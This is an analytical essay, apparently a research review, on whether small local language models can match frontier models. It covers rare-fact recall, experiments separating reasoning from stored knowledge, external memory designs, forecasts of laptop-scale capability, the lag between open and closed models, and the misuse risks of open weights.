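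So a model's capacity may be full, but mostly of things other than rare facts. A developer could then improve recall without adding parameters by filtering junk out of the training data, as Karpathy proposes, and repeating rare facts more often. The flat trend shows that developers of open models hadn't done this by April 2026. One LessWrong commenter argued that they have little commercial reason to, because rare facts are worth less to them than more synthetic data or reinforcement learning. If developers start leaving rare facts out, tests like Li's will increasingly underestimate the sizes of new models.

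### Knowing less without guessing more

For someone choosing a small model, how often it makes up an answer instead of declining to give one may matter as much as how many answers it gets right. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, found that accuracy rose clearly with size among open models but that larger models did not consistently make up fewer answers. NVIDIA's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano scored higher on the benchmark's reliability index than some larger models.

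Li's data also support this. On the three hardest tiers, when GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini didn't answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer 98 to 99% of the time instead of declining. The figure was 3 to 4% for GPT-5's mini and nano versions and 89 to 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models. OpenAI changed this behaviour within one generation and didn't need larger models to do it. Karpathy's cognitive core would need to decline instead of guessing, because a model that invents a missing fact won't look it up.

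## Whether reasoning can be separated from stored knowledge

Karpathy's cognitive core works only if it can reason well without storing the facts it would look up. Researchers can test this by removing knowledge from a model and checking whether it still reasons well, or by keeping the number of parameters fixed and trying to improve only the reasoning.

Discussions of the idea often run together three claims:

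- Knowledge and reasoning scale differently, so extra parameters help one more than the other.
- Developers can store facts apart from the parameters that do the reasoning.
- A small core with access to the facts can reason as well as a large model.

A cognitive core depends on the last claim, which the other two don't imply. Even if size helps knowledge more than reasoning, it may still help reasoning a great deal. A developer might also move every rare fact into a database and find that the remaining core still needs 100 billion parameters to reason well.

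### Size helps knowledge more than reasoning

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best balance between model size and training data for a given compute budget depends on the skill. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, and measured the probability that each model assigned to the right answers in 19 datasets. The best model for factual questions was larger than the best model for predicting text in general, while the best model for code was smaller and had trained on more text.

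The training mix could explain this, because 58% of the documents were rich in facts and only 20% contained code. Roberts and colleagues therefore trained more models on mixes with between 11% and just over 80% code, and others on mixes with between 22% and 85% fact-rich text. The best model size for code increased with the share of code in the mix. But when each kind of text made up the same share of its mix, the best model for factual questions was still larger than the best model for code.

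They could run this check only at the smallest compute budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Code is also an imperfect measure of reasoning, since programmers have to remember languages and libraries. The best model size was larger on tests that included rarer programming languages than on tests in Python alone, as you'd expect if coding is partly recall.

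Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) compared 15 already-trained models in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. Each model answered the MMLU questions twice, once immediately and once after writing out its reasoning. The researchers treat the immediate score as a measure of knowledge and the change in score after reasoning as a measure of reasoning.

| Model | Immediate score | Score after reasoning | Wrong answers that reasoning corrected | Right answers that reasoning spoiled |
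|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 35.1 | 35.1 | 29.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 52.4 | 55.9 | 35.9% | 25.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60.3 | 65.7 | 40.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 81.1 | 82.4 | 38.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 79.5 | 81.1 | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 77.7 | 85.6 | 54.6% | 5.5% |

From the smallest Llama to the largest, the score for immediate answers rose by 46 points, while the gain from reasoning peaked at 5.4 points in the 8-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues conclude that size helps knowledge more than reasoning, and that reasoning improves mainly between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The smaller gain in larger models is partly an artefact, because a model that gets 81% right immediately has few errors left to correct. The share of errors corrected avoids this problem, and it hardly changed between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.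 However, models continued to abandon fewer right answers as size increased.

The two scores don't isolate the two abilities well. Even a quick answer to a mathematics question takes some calculation, and Gekhman and colleagues showed that written reasoning also helps a model recall facts. The last two rows of the table are more informative. QwQ, which is the same size as the Qwen model but has had extra training in reasoning, corrected 55% of its errors, compared with 34% for Qwen. No increase in size among the Llama models made that much difference.

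These results and the flat trend in Li's rare-fact scores are good evidence that knowledge and reasoning scale differently, but they don't show that reasoning stops improving with size.

### Reusing layers improves reasoning but not storage

A model can do more computation with the same parameters if it runs its layers several times. *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects storage and reasoning separately. In the storage test, models with 5 million to 20 million parameters had to memorise a sequence of 640,000 random numbers. Models with more parameters stored more of the sequence, but running the layers two or three times made almost no difference.

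The reasoning test used generated word problems that took up to 15 steps of arithmetic. A typical problem states how the numbers of backpacks in several classrooms depend on one another, and the model has to work out one of those numbers. Each problem contains every fact needed to solve it. A four-layer model with 50 million parameters solved 46.3% of the hardest problems when it ran its layers once and 62.05% when it ran them three times. An ordinary 12-layer model with 150 million parameters solved 61.15%.

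With only 500 test problems, those last two scores are a tie. The small model matched one with three times its parameters, but it did about as much computation for each token, since both passed the data through 12 layers. The experiment therefore separates reasoning from parameter count but not from computation. More passes didn't always help. In one case, doubling the effective depth from 16 layers to 32 lowered the accuracy.

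*CHASE* (2026) reports a more extreme result on a synthetic task in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. At the hardest level, a four-layer model scored 7.5% when it ran its layers once and 99.35% when it ran them six times. A 12-layer model that ran its layers twice did the same amount of computation and had three times as many parameters in its layers, but scored only 38.4%.

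Reusing layers must therefore help in some way beyond adding computation. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) suggests that such tasks require applying the same procedure repeatedly. An ordinary model has to learn the procedure again in layers at different depths, while a looped model can learn it once. The paper also reports that looping improves how a model uses its knowledge without increasing how much it can store.

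These are the best demonstrations that reasoning can improve without adding parameters. But the tasks are close to ideal for the method, because each repeats a few simple operations. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet established whether their approach works in very large models trained on ordinary text.

### Removing memorised material from a trained model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried the opposite experiment. The researchers, from the company Goodfire, removed memorised material from OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, without retraining it:

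1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the activity around the weights in its feed-forward layers, where earlier research had found that models keep many of their facts.
2. They split those weights into components and estimated how sharply the average loss would change if each component changed. A component that many texts rely on has a large effect on the average. One that the model uses only to recite a particular passage has very little.
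3. They kept the components with the largest effects and deleted the rest.

The edited model recited much less of its training text and recalled fewer facts. It could still answer questions from a passage in the prompt and reason logically, and its reasoning even improved on some tests. This is close to what a cognitive core requires.

However, arithmetic got worse along with factual recall. Merullo and colleagues suggest that both depend on narrow, specialised parts of the weights. A core could use a calculator for arithmetic, but the result shows that a skill most people would call reasoning can depend on the same kind of parameters as facts.

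The result also bears on an argument by Goedecke, who points out that people learn reasoning techniques from concrete examples and can apply them generally only after a lot of practice. The examples may be "load-bearing", so that a model that lost them would lose the technique too. But a model doesn't necessarily need to keep an example after learning from it. The edited model could still reason logically after losing much of what it had memorised, but its arithmetic did not survive, so Goedecke may be right about some techniques and wrong about others.

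*Memorization Sinks* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. Memorisation often uses a model's general abilities, so removing it after training tends to damage them. The paper instead isolates memorisation during training, which has worked in small experiments.

Even a perfect edit would not show whether a small model can reason as well as a large one, because OLMo-2 had 7 billion parameters while it was learning to reason and may have needed them.

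### Storing rare facts outside the core

Developers can also keep facts and reasoning apart from the start. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) built a small core model at Apple and gave it a large bank of extra parameters. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and kept splitting until the lowest level had 65,536 groups. Groups at each level can have their own block of parameters. When a question arrives, the system finds the closest groups and attaches their blocks to the core.

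A block changes only when the model trains on documents from that block's group. Unrelated text therefore can't overwrite a rare fact stored there, whereas in an ordinary model it can. The core trains on everything, so it should learn what all the topics have in common.

An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the right atomic number for the least common chemical elements 17% of the time. Adding memory blocks about a tenth of its size raised this to 83%. A test on a 410-million-parameter version showed that the facts were in the memory. Its accuracy across all elements fell from 70% to 20% when the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank.

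Whether this counts as a saving depends on which parameters one counts:

| Model | Parameters in use | Total parameters | Training tokens | Specific knowledge | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small core alone | 160 million | 160 million | 1.1 trillion | 34.1% | 45.9% |
| Small core with memory | 178 million | 4.8 billion | 2.2 trillion | 40.3% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary model | 410 million | 410 million | 2.2 trillion | 41.1% | 53.2% |
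| Larger ordinary model | 1.4 billion | 1.4 billion | 1.1 trillion | 49.7% | 61.2% |

With its memory, the small core nearly matched a model more than twice its running size on tests that need specific knowledge. At equal total size it would do much worse, since the 1.4-billion-parameter model did far better with less than a third of the total parameters. The design is still useful on a phone, where storage is plentiful and fast memory is scarce.

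The last column, which averages tests of reading comprehension and everyday inference, matters more for the cognitive core. The small core remained 4.5 points behind the 410-million-parameter model on this average. The memory supplied facts but did not make up for the core's other weaknesses. Pouransari and colleagues leave improving the core's reasoning to future work.

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, used a second language model as the memory. For each position in a 207-billion-token text collection, they searched for similar contexts elsewhere in the collection and noted which tokens came next. The memory model learned to predict the results of this search directly, so it doesn't need to search when it runs. The core and the memory read the same prompt, and the system mixes their predictions:

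final probability = (1 − α) × core's probability + α × memory's probability

Suppose the core gives the right year a probability of 0.1, the memory gives it 0.7, and α is 0.4. The final probability is 0.06 + 0.28 = 0.34.

Separating the core from the memory brought only a small gain at equal total size. A core of 1.4 billion parameters paired with a memory of the same size averaged 34.36 on 17 tests, compared with 33.89 for a single model of 2.8 billion. The result was more impressive for a core of 410 million parameters with a memory of 6.9 billion, which scored about the same as a 12-billion-parameter model (37.34) with 39% fewer parameters.

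However, the small core can't be credited with matching the large model, because the memory may be doing most of the reasoning as well as storing knowledge. The memory is a complete language model, 17 times the size of the core. It started as a copy of an ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter model, which scores 36.30 by itself, and then received as much training again. Running the memory alone would show how much the core contributes.

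The tests also provide little evidence about reasoning. The largest gains were in factual recall, such as a rise from 8.3% to 17.1% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning with four options per question, every model scored between 21% and 24%, no better than guessing.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, made a stricter comparison in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They added a table of learned entries to a mixture-of-experts model and removed enough experts to keep the total at 27 billion parameters. Computation per token also stayed the same. The model uses the last few tokens to find an entry, and a gate reduces the entry's influence when it doesn't fit the context.

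The model with the table gained 3.4 points on MMLU and 5.0 on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary model uses several early layers to recognise a name or stock phrase that spans several tokens. Looking the phrase up in the table frees those layers for other work. So separate storage can improve reasoning even when the total number of parameters stays the same.

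The best results came from giving the table 20 to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token, which is some way from a tiny core with a huge memory. The memory module in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is close to this, with about 26% of the model's total parameters. When the table took up too much of the budget, the loss rose again, because looking things up couldn't replace the experts' computation.

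Developers can store many facts outside a model's core. *Co-LMLM* (2026) keeps facts in a searchable external memory, and its factual precision fell substantially when the researchers switched off lookups. But none of these systems removes all knowledge from the core, and none shows that a small core can reason as well as a large one.

### Small models make less use of help

A core that looks things up has to detect when it lacks information and then use what it finds. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, tested this with eight reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters. They cut off failed attempts at mathematics and science problems partway and had the model continue several times from that point. They called the failure a knowledge bottleneck if no continuation succeeded, and otherwise concluded that the model could still solve the problem by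 itself.

The researchers then restarted the failed attempts with one of three additions: a prompt to double-check, a relevant hint from DeepSeek-V4-Pro that didn't reveal the answer, or a hint for an unrelated problem. At knowledge bottlenecks, the relevant hint helped far more than the prompt to double-check, and the unrelated hint did almost nothing. Small models reached these bottlenecks more often than larger models and gained less from relevant hints, although they had more room to improve.

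This is the most direct evidence that a small core needs more than access to facts. However, the term "knowledge bottleneck" may be misleading, because a model can fail repeatedly when it can't find the right approach, and a hint from a much stronger model may supply a reasoning step as well as a fact.

Lee and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model, FlyBy-4B, to ask stronger models for help. The stronger models see only FlyBy-4B's question, not the original problem. The researchers tested FlyBy-4B on 1,158 problems that its base model, Qwen3-4B, rarely solved. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was right.

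| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained to retrieve documents | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6% |
| FlyBy-4B | 46.0% |
| FlyBy-8B | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.9% |

The problems were chosen because they were hard for Qwen3-4B, which exaggerates FlyBy-4B's improvement over it, but FlyBy-4B also outperformed a model more than three times its size. Using help is therefore partly a skill that models can learn through training.

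Retrieving documents raised the score by less than 5 points, whereas querying a stronger model raised it by almost 25. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to more precise questions and shorter answers. The difference would also be expected if the small model lacked reasoning as well as facts and got some of its reasoning from the models it queried. With the same helpers available, the 8-billion-parameter version still did better than the 4-billion-parameter one.

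### When reasoning itself needs parameters

In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that can draw conclusions from facts stored in its weights. They trained models from scratch on networks of facts, then asked about links that the training data implied but left out. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The models had to choose one of ten answers without writing out any reasoning.

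For each network, accuracy stopped improving at a certain model size. Larger models could match that accuracy but sometimes overfitted when trained too long. The necessary size grew with the network's complexity, which Wang and colleagues measured by how unpredictable a random walk along its links is. Each additional bit of complexity required about 124 more parameters, or 0.008 bits per parameter. This figure isn't comparable to the 2 bits per parameter for storing facts, because the two measure different things.

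So no single model size is enough for all reasoning, at least of this kind. Adding entities, types of relation or individual facts increased the necessary size, but adding logical rules had little effect. The models seem to have used their parameters mainly for the material they reasoned about. A cognitive core that reads its facts from the prompt might do without most of those parameters, though these experiments didn't test that.

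Goedecke's second argument applies even if a model can look facts up. According to Anthropic's research on the internal workings of models, a question about dogs activates only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, whereas a large model also has patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" or "pet". If good reasoning depends on broad concepts, and these don't fit into a small model, a database can't supply them. The experiments with looped layers don't address this, because their problems involve only a few fixed operations. Better training might give small models broader concepts, so Goedecke's argument is a reason to doubt that small models can reason well, but it doesn't show that they can't.

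*HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model that reuses its layers and did well on two mathematics tests after training on only 40 billion unique tokens. The paper suggests that reasoning may need much less memorised knowledge than usual. But much of the training text was in the form of tasks, so the model, like VibeThinker-3B, may have learned only particular kinds of problem.

### What would settle whether a small core is enough

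Researchers could train models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, using the same data and post-training, and test them on problems set in an invented world. The prompt would contain all the relevant facts, so the larger models would gain nothing from having memorised more about the real world. The problems would have to be unlike those in training, and hard enough that even the largest model failed many of them.

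If the scores levelled off at a few billion parameters, a small core would be enough for that kind of reasoning. If they kept rising, larger models would have an advantage that looking facts up can't replace. Testing looped versions of the small models, with as much computation per token as the large ones, would show whether that advantage came from the parameters or the computation.

A second round could put the facts in a searchable collection with many irrelevant ones, so that each model would have to work out what to look for. A small core might do well when given the right facts but fail to work out which ones it needs. The hint experiments by Lee and colleagues are the closest to the proposed test so far. In those experiments, larger models made better use of the same kind of help.

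## What forecasts about small local models should be taken to mean

Forecasts that a small model on a laptop will soon match today's best models are usually about benchmark scores. Whether such a model would also know as much, learn as quickly or work as reliably depends on things researchers only partly understand, including how much reasoning ability fits in a small number of parameters. Two forecasts from 2026 are specific enough to check.

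### Osman's forecast for a gaming card

Ahmad Osman (2026), in the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, predicted that a model equivalent to GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card with 32 GB of memory, within about 18 months, or by late 2027. GLM-5.2 is the same size as GLM-5, with 744 billion total parameters and 40 billion active. Osman, who runs a company that helps people use local models, expects a new, much smaller model to match GLM-5.2's ability, rather than GLM-5.2 itself to fit on the card.

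His main evidence is the densing law, which he summarises as a halving of the necessary parameters every three and a half months. The arithmetic is short:

18 ÷ 3.5 = 5.14 halvings

744 billion ÷ 2^5.14 ≈ 21 billion parameters

At 4 bits per parameter, 21 billion parameters take up 10.5 GB by the memory rule, or about 13 GB if the file has as much overhead as the one Willison downloaded. That leaves more than half the card free, so Osman has some reason to call the forecast conservative. The result depends heavily on the rate, though:

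| Time for the size to halve | Size after 18 months | Approximate 4-bit file |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 21 billion | 13 GB |
| 5 months | 61 billion | 38 GB |
| 7 months | 125 billion | 78 GB |

If the true halving time is five months, the model will not fit on the card. The densing law's rate comes from a long extrapolation and from benchmarks that developers optimise for, so an error of that size is quite possible.

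The calculation also starts from the total parameter count. Osman said that whether the law applies to dense or activated parameters is "a different story", but the answer matters a lot here because a dense model with 40 billion parameters, GLM-5.2's active count, would already fit on the card at 4 bits.

Osman doesn't name a test for whether his forecast has come true. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, he may be nearly right already. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) listed GLM-5.2 at 51 in June, and the dense Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on the card at 4 bits, had scored 46 a month earlier. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the index, but a gap of about 5 points looks easy to close in 18 months. If "equivalent" means able to do everything GLM-5.2 can do, one index score is much weaker evidence of how close the small models are.

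### Pateder's forecast for an ordinary laptop

In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Saagar Pateder forecasts that an open model as good as Claude Fable 5 will first run on an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory in early 2029. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and it scored 60 on the same index.

Pateder follows index scores over time for the best closed models, the best open models and the open models that fit into various amounts of memory, then extends the trends. The forecast assumes that open models trail closed ones by about four months and that laptops don't improve. Better hardware would bring the date forward. A machine in the smallest memory tier costs about $1,000 today and one in the largest about $5,000.

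Pateder says the date is for matching Fable 5 on benchmarks, and expects equal performance on real work to take another 6 to 12 months. This puts the forecast for practical capability between mid-2029 and early 2030.

Osman's arithmetic gives a rough check. Anthropic hasn't published Fable 5's size, but *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions* includes an outside guess of 10 trillion total parameters for Mythos, the model class Fable 5 belongs to. A 16 GB laptop could hold about 16 billion parameters at 4 bits and still have room for other software. Shrinking from 10 trillion to 16 billion is a 625-fold reduction, or about 9.3 halvings. At 3.5 months per halving, that would take 32 to 33 months from June 2026, which also gives early 2029.

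This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations extend similar benchmark trends. Halving the guessed model size would move the date by only 3.5 months. A halving time of five months would move it to spring 2030.

### How far local and open models trail the best

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, from August 2025, measured past progress rather than projecting it forward. Epoch found that the best models that run on a single top gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, just above the 52 of OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. Epoch warned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks.

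As of late October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, had no newer estimate for gaming cards. Qwen3.8-27B passed Claude Opus 4.5's score on ARC-AGI-2 about eight months later, which suggests that the range still holds for at least one test.

Epoch has more recent figures for open models of any size. Most of these models need far more memory than a gaming card has. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model wasn't significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

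The test for "caught up" was generous, since an open model counted as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated resamplings of the benchmark data. When Edwards and Emberson required a higher score, the gap grew to six months. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate the 8-point gap equals nearly seven months of progress. The estimate also leaves out closed models that laboratories have built but not released.

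The lag is longer on some kinds of test. Epoch AI put it at about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in September 2026, and 6 to 7 months for hacking skills in October. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers can't easily practise for. Some of that difference may arise because the companies that host open models for testing can run them poorly, which can lower their scores.

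Whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking depends on how one measures it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent history into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. That time roughly halved from one period to the next, reaching 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents. But Edwards and Emberson found that the average gap had grown slightly, from three months to four. Both can be right, because closed models also improve faster than they used to, so an open model may match an old target sooner and still be just as far behind the newest one.

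If the leading score keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will be 21 points higher after 18 months. At that rate, even if Osman's forecast came true and a model running on a gaming card matched GLM-5.2 in late 2027, it would still be far behind the best models of that time. Osman accepts that some gap will always remain.

### A laptop score that "doubles"

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that runs on a 128 GB MacBook Pro, the most expensive laptop Apple sold. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The article describes this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

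Much of the improvement is real, but "doubling" doesn't mean much here. Transistors can be counted, so one chip can have twice as many as another, but a model that scores 40 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20 in any comparable sense. Adding 20 points to every score would preserve the models' ranking and the gaps between them, but it would turn 10 and 47 into 30 and 67 and lengthen the doubling time to about 21 months. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 three years later, and this rise of only a quarter doesn't show that progress was slow.

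The article extends its trend to a score of roughly 75 by May 2027. Doubling every 10.7 months would instead give 102, which an average of test scores presumably can't reach. Artificial Analysis revised the index twice during the period, and the article warns that the company will probably revise it again.

The article's latest entry, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, runs locally but is not small, with 284 billion parameters. The series therefore reflects both better models and better ways of fitting large models into a laptop, and the latter do little for a 16 GB device. However, Qwen3.6-27B scored within a point of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with fewer than half the parameters of Llama 3 70B, which scored 10 in 2024. So small models improved nearly as much on this index as the series suggests.

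### How many real questions local models can answer

A local model may meet a user's needs without matching Fable 5. Pateder asks Claude about cooking, fitness and cars, and noticed no big difference on such questions when Fable 5 replaced its predecessors. If most requests are like these, local models could take over many of them before they match the best models on difficult tests.

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving about a million single-turn queries (one question, one answer) to more than 20 local models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters. Half the queries were real messages to ChatGPT, nearly all the rest were reasoning problems, and the remainder came from two smaller sets of exam questions. Intelligence per watt, meaning accuracy divided by the power the computer draws, rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025.

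The paper's most quoted result is that local models answered 88.7% of the queries. This counts a query as answered if any of the local models got it right, so reaching that figure in practice would require always picking the best model for each query. The best single model, gpt-oss-120B, answered 71.3%, up from 23.2% for the best local model in 2023.

Choosing the best of so many attempts makes the local models look better than they are. One of the exam sets has ten options per question, and if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models don't guess independently, so the true effect is smaller, but it helps explain how the best-of-local score could beat the best of three leading closed models on three of the four sets. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect.

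gpt-oss-120B scored higher than GPT-5 on chat but much lower on reasoning. On the ChatGPT messages, an answer counted as a success if another language model judged it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B. gpt-oss-120B succeeded on 89.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 89.5% and GPT-5 on 81.9%. Either these messages were too easy to separate the models or the judge couldn't tell good answers from very good ones. On the reasoning problems, which had reference answers, gpt-oss-120B scored 65.0% and GPT-5 82.9%. The paper gives two figures for the share of reasoning problems that at least one local model solved, 88.3% in the main results and 63.0% in an appendix, so the overall figure of 88.7% may be too high.

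Larger models still scored higher, with averages of 49.6% for Qwen3-4B, 57.5% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 60.0% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Gpt-oss-120B did better still, but its 120 billion total parameters need a machine with a lot of memory. On the hardest reasoning problems, local models' success rate rose only from 3.3% in 2023 to 4.7% in 2025, partly because the researchers defined this group as problems that current models couldn't solve.

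Single-turn queries leave out long conversations, tool use, large documents, and most of what agents do. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small check on 245 agent tasks. The strongest local set-up, running MiniMax-M2.5, completed 14.2% of the general-assistant tasks in GAIA and 37.5% of a set of command-line tasks. The same model on a server scored about 2 percentage points higher on each. This shows that a laptop can run the model nearly as well as a data centre can, but the check didn't compare local models with the best closed ones.

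*Small Is Beautiful* (2026), a blog post, cites the study in support of a prediction that nearly all use of AI models, except the largest, will move to local machines. The data can't support that much because they measure the share of queries, not the share of the work or of the money people will pay. One long programming job may be worth more to a customer than thousands of requests for recipes. The paper recommends sending easy queries to local models and hard ones to the cloud. In its simulation, this saved 59 to 64% of energy, computation and cost, even when the system chose the right destination only 80% of the time.

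### What would arrive under each view of intelligence

If a developer released a 21-billion-parameter model in late 2027 that matched GLM-5.2 on the usual benchmarks, the four views of intelligence would lead to different conclusions about what users had.

If intelligence means the general ability that comes with size and training, equal scores on many tests would be good evidence of equal intelligence, provided developers had not prepared for those tests. The Chinchilla formula suggests that a small model would struggle to reach equal intelligence. Under its published coefficients, no amount of training data would let a dense 21-billion-parameter model predict text as well as a dense 744-billion-parameter model trained on GLM-5's 28.5 trillion tokens. The small model could match a dense model with 40 billion parameters, GLM-5's active count, trained on the same number of tokens, but it would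 need about 135 trillion tokens. GLM-5 is a mixture of experts, so it falls somewhere between those two cases.

The formula assumes 2022 data and methods, and Osman is betting that both will keep improving. A fair test would compare the two models on text written after both finished training and on a wide range of new tests that neither developer had seen. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 on popular benchmarks but trailed it on everything else would still be less capable overall.

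The forecast is easiest to believe if you think reasoning fits in a small core. On that view, small local models would become capable at mathematics, programming and other verifiable tasks, but would still lack rare facts. Open models' recall of rare facts stayed flat at a given size from 2023 to 2026, and on Li's revised line a model 35 times smaller would score roughly 25 points lower. Osman's own example of progress shows a milder version of this split. He says that Qwen3.6-27B beats the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, but the write-up of his talk adds that the larger model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

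If both models answered the same difficult questions, first from memory and then with all the relevant facts in the prompt, the results would show whether the small model lacked only facts.

On Chollet's view, the forecast is almost no evidence about intelligence, because a developer can raise a model's benchmark scores by giving it more practice. Tests of whether a model learns during the task would be more informative. ARC-AGI-3 is one, and lighter models scored under 3% on it as late as November 2026. Another is EBR-bench, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a complex board game that tests whether models improve with experience. Epoch reported in July that models struggled to improve.

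Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in about June 2026, so GLM-5.2 probably couldn't learn much from unfamiliar games either. A small model could therefore match GLM-5.2 on this kind of test without being able to learn much from such games. Matching GPT-6 Astra would be much harder, and neither forecast mentions doing so.

If capability belongs to the whole system, it depends on the hardware as well as the weights. GLM-5.2 can handle a million tokens at once. The 21-billion-parameter model would leave about 19 GB of the card free for context, which is enough for a million tokens at 890 bytes each, as in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but not at 37 kilobytes each, as in VibeThinker-3B. Local machines are also slow. In the agent tasks that Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran, an Apple desktop took about 11 times as long as a server with eight H100 chips, so it could make far fewer attempts in the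 same time.

Better harnesses could instead make local agents useful sooner than the bare models' scores predict. To test this, researchers could give each model its best harness and intended hardware, set the same deadline, and count only the jobs it completes on every run. The experience of Cloutier and colleagues suggests that the results would differ from benchmark scores. The open model Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but they preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic had built around it.

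When Osman's forecast might come true depends on how it is read. If it is about benchmark scores, it could come true early. If it is about knowledge of rare facts, late 2027 is implausible unless developers change how they train small models. If it is about reliable agents, no trend is long enough to extrapolate.

### What could slow the trend

Both forecasts depend on developers continuing to release capable models openly. Most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, which could stop releasing them. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* outlines three possible paths for a future Chinese model at the level of Mythos: its developer releases it openly, offers it to selected companies before giving consumers limited access, or keeps it inside laboratories and government ministries. Even if companies kept their best models closed, they might still release small ones openly, as Google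 does with Gemma.

Limits on distillation would affect the two forecasts differently. Small models get much of their knowledge by distillation from stronger models, and Cloutier and colleagues count distillation among the ways that other laboratories catch up. If the owners of closed models hid more of their models' reasoning or blocked customers who collected large numbers of answers, a small copy of Fable 5 would be harder to build. A small copy of GLM-5.2 would be less affected, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 itself.

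Chip rules could matter even for models that run on a single card, because a small model that takes little compute to run may take a lot to train. In the Chinchilla example, training 21 billion parameters on 135 trillion tokens takes 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about 2.5 times the training compute of GLM-5. Generating good synthetic data and running reinforcement learning add to that total. A developer with fewer chips would have to choose between making its largest model better and making its small models denser.

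The forecast depends partly on what users will have to pay for memory. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that lasting price increases could slow the spread of larger local models. Pateder assumes that $1,000 will buy the same laptop in 2029 as in 2026, which looks cautious if memory gets cheaper and optimistic if it gets more expensive.

The trend could also end because models become too small to hold even the grammar and common knowledge that every task requires. Nobody knows at what size that happens, but halving every 3.5 months would take a model from 21 billion parameters to 2 billion in another year.

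### Misuse of a model that nobody can withdraw

Osman tells listeners to own their models so that "nothing gets taken away from you". But a model that nobody can take away is also hard to control. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns, suspend customers and withdraw the model. It can do none of this once the weights are on someone else's computer. Users can also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

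In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Neil Thompson describes how the effects of advanced capabilities depend on the size of the models that have them. If only large models have them, a few companies or countries will dominate, and the main security problem will be preventing theft of the weights, since running a stolen model costs far less than training one. If small models have them too, the technology will spread widely, giving better tools to both people in developing countries and cybercriminals.

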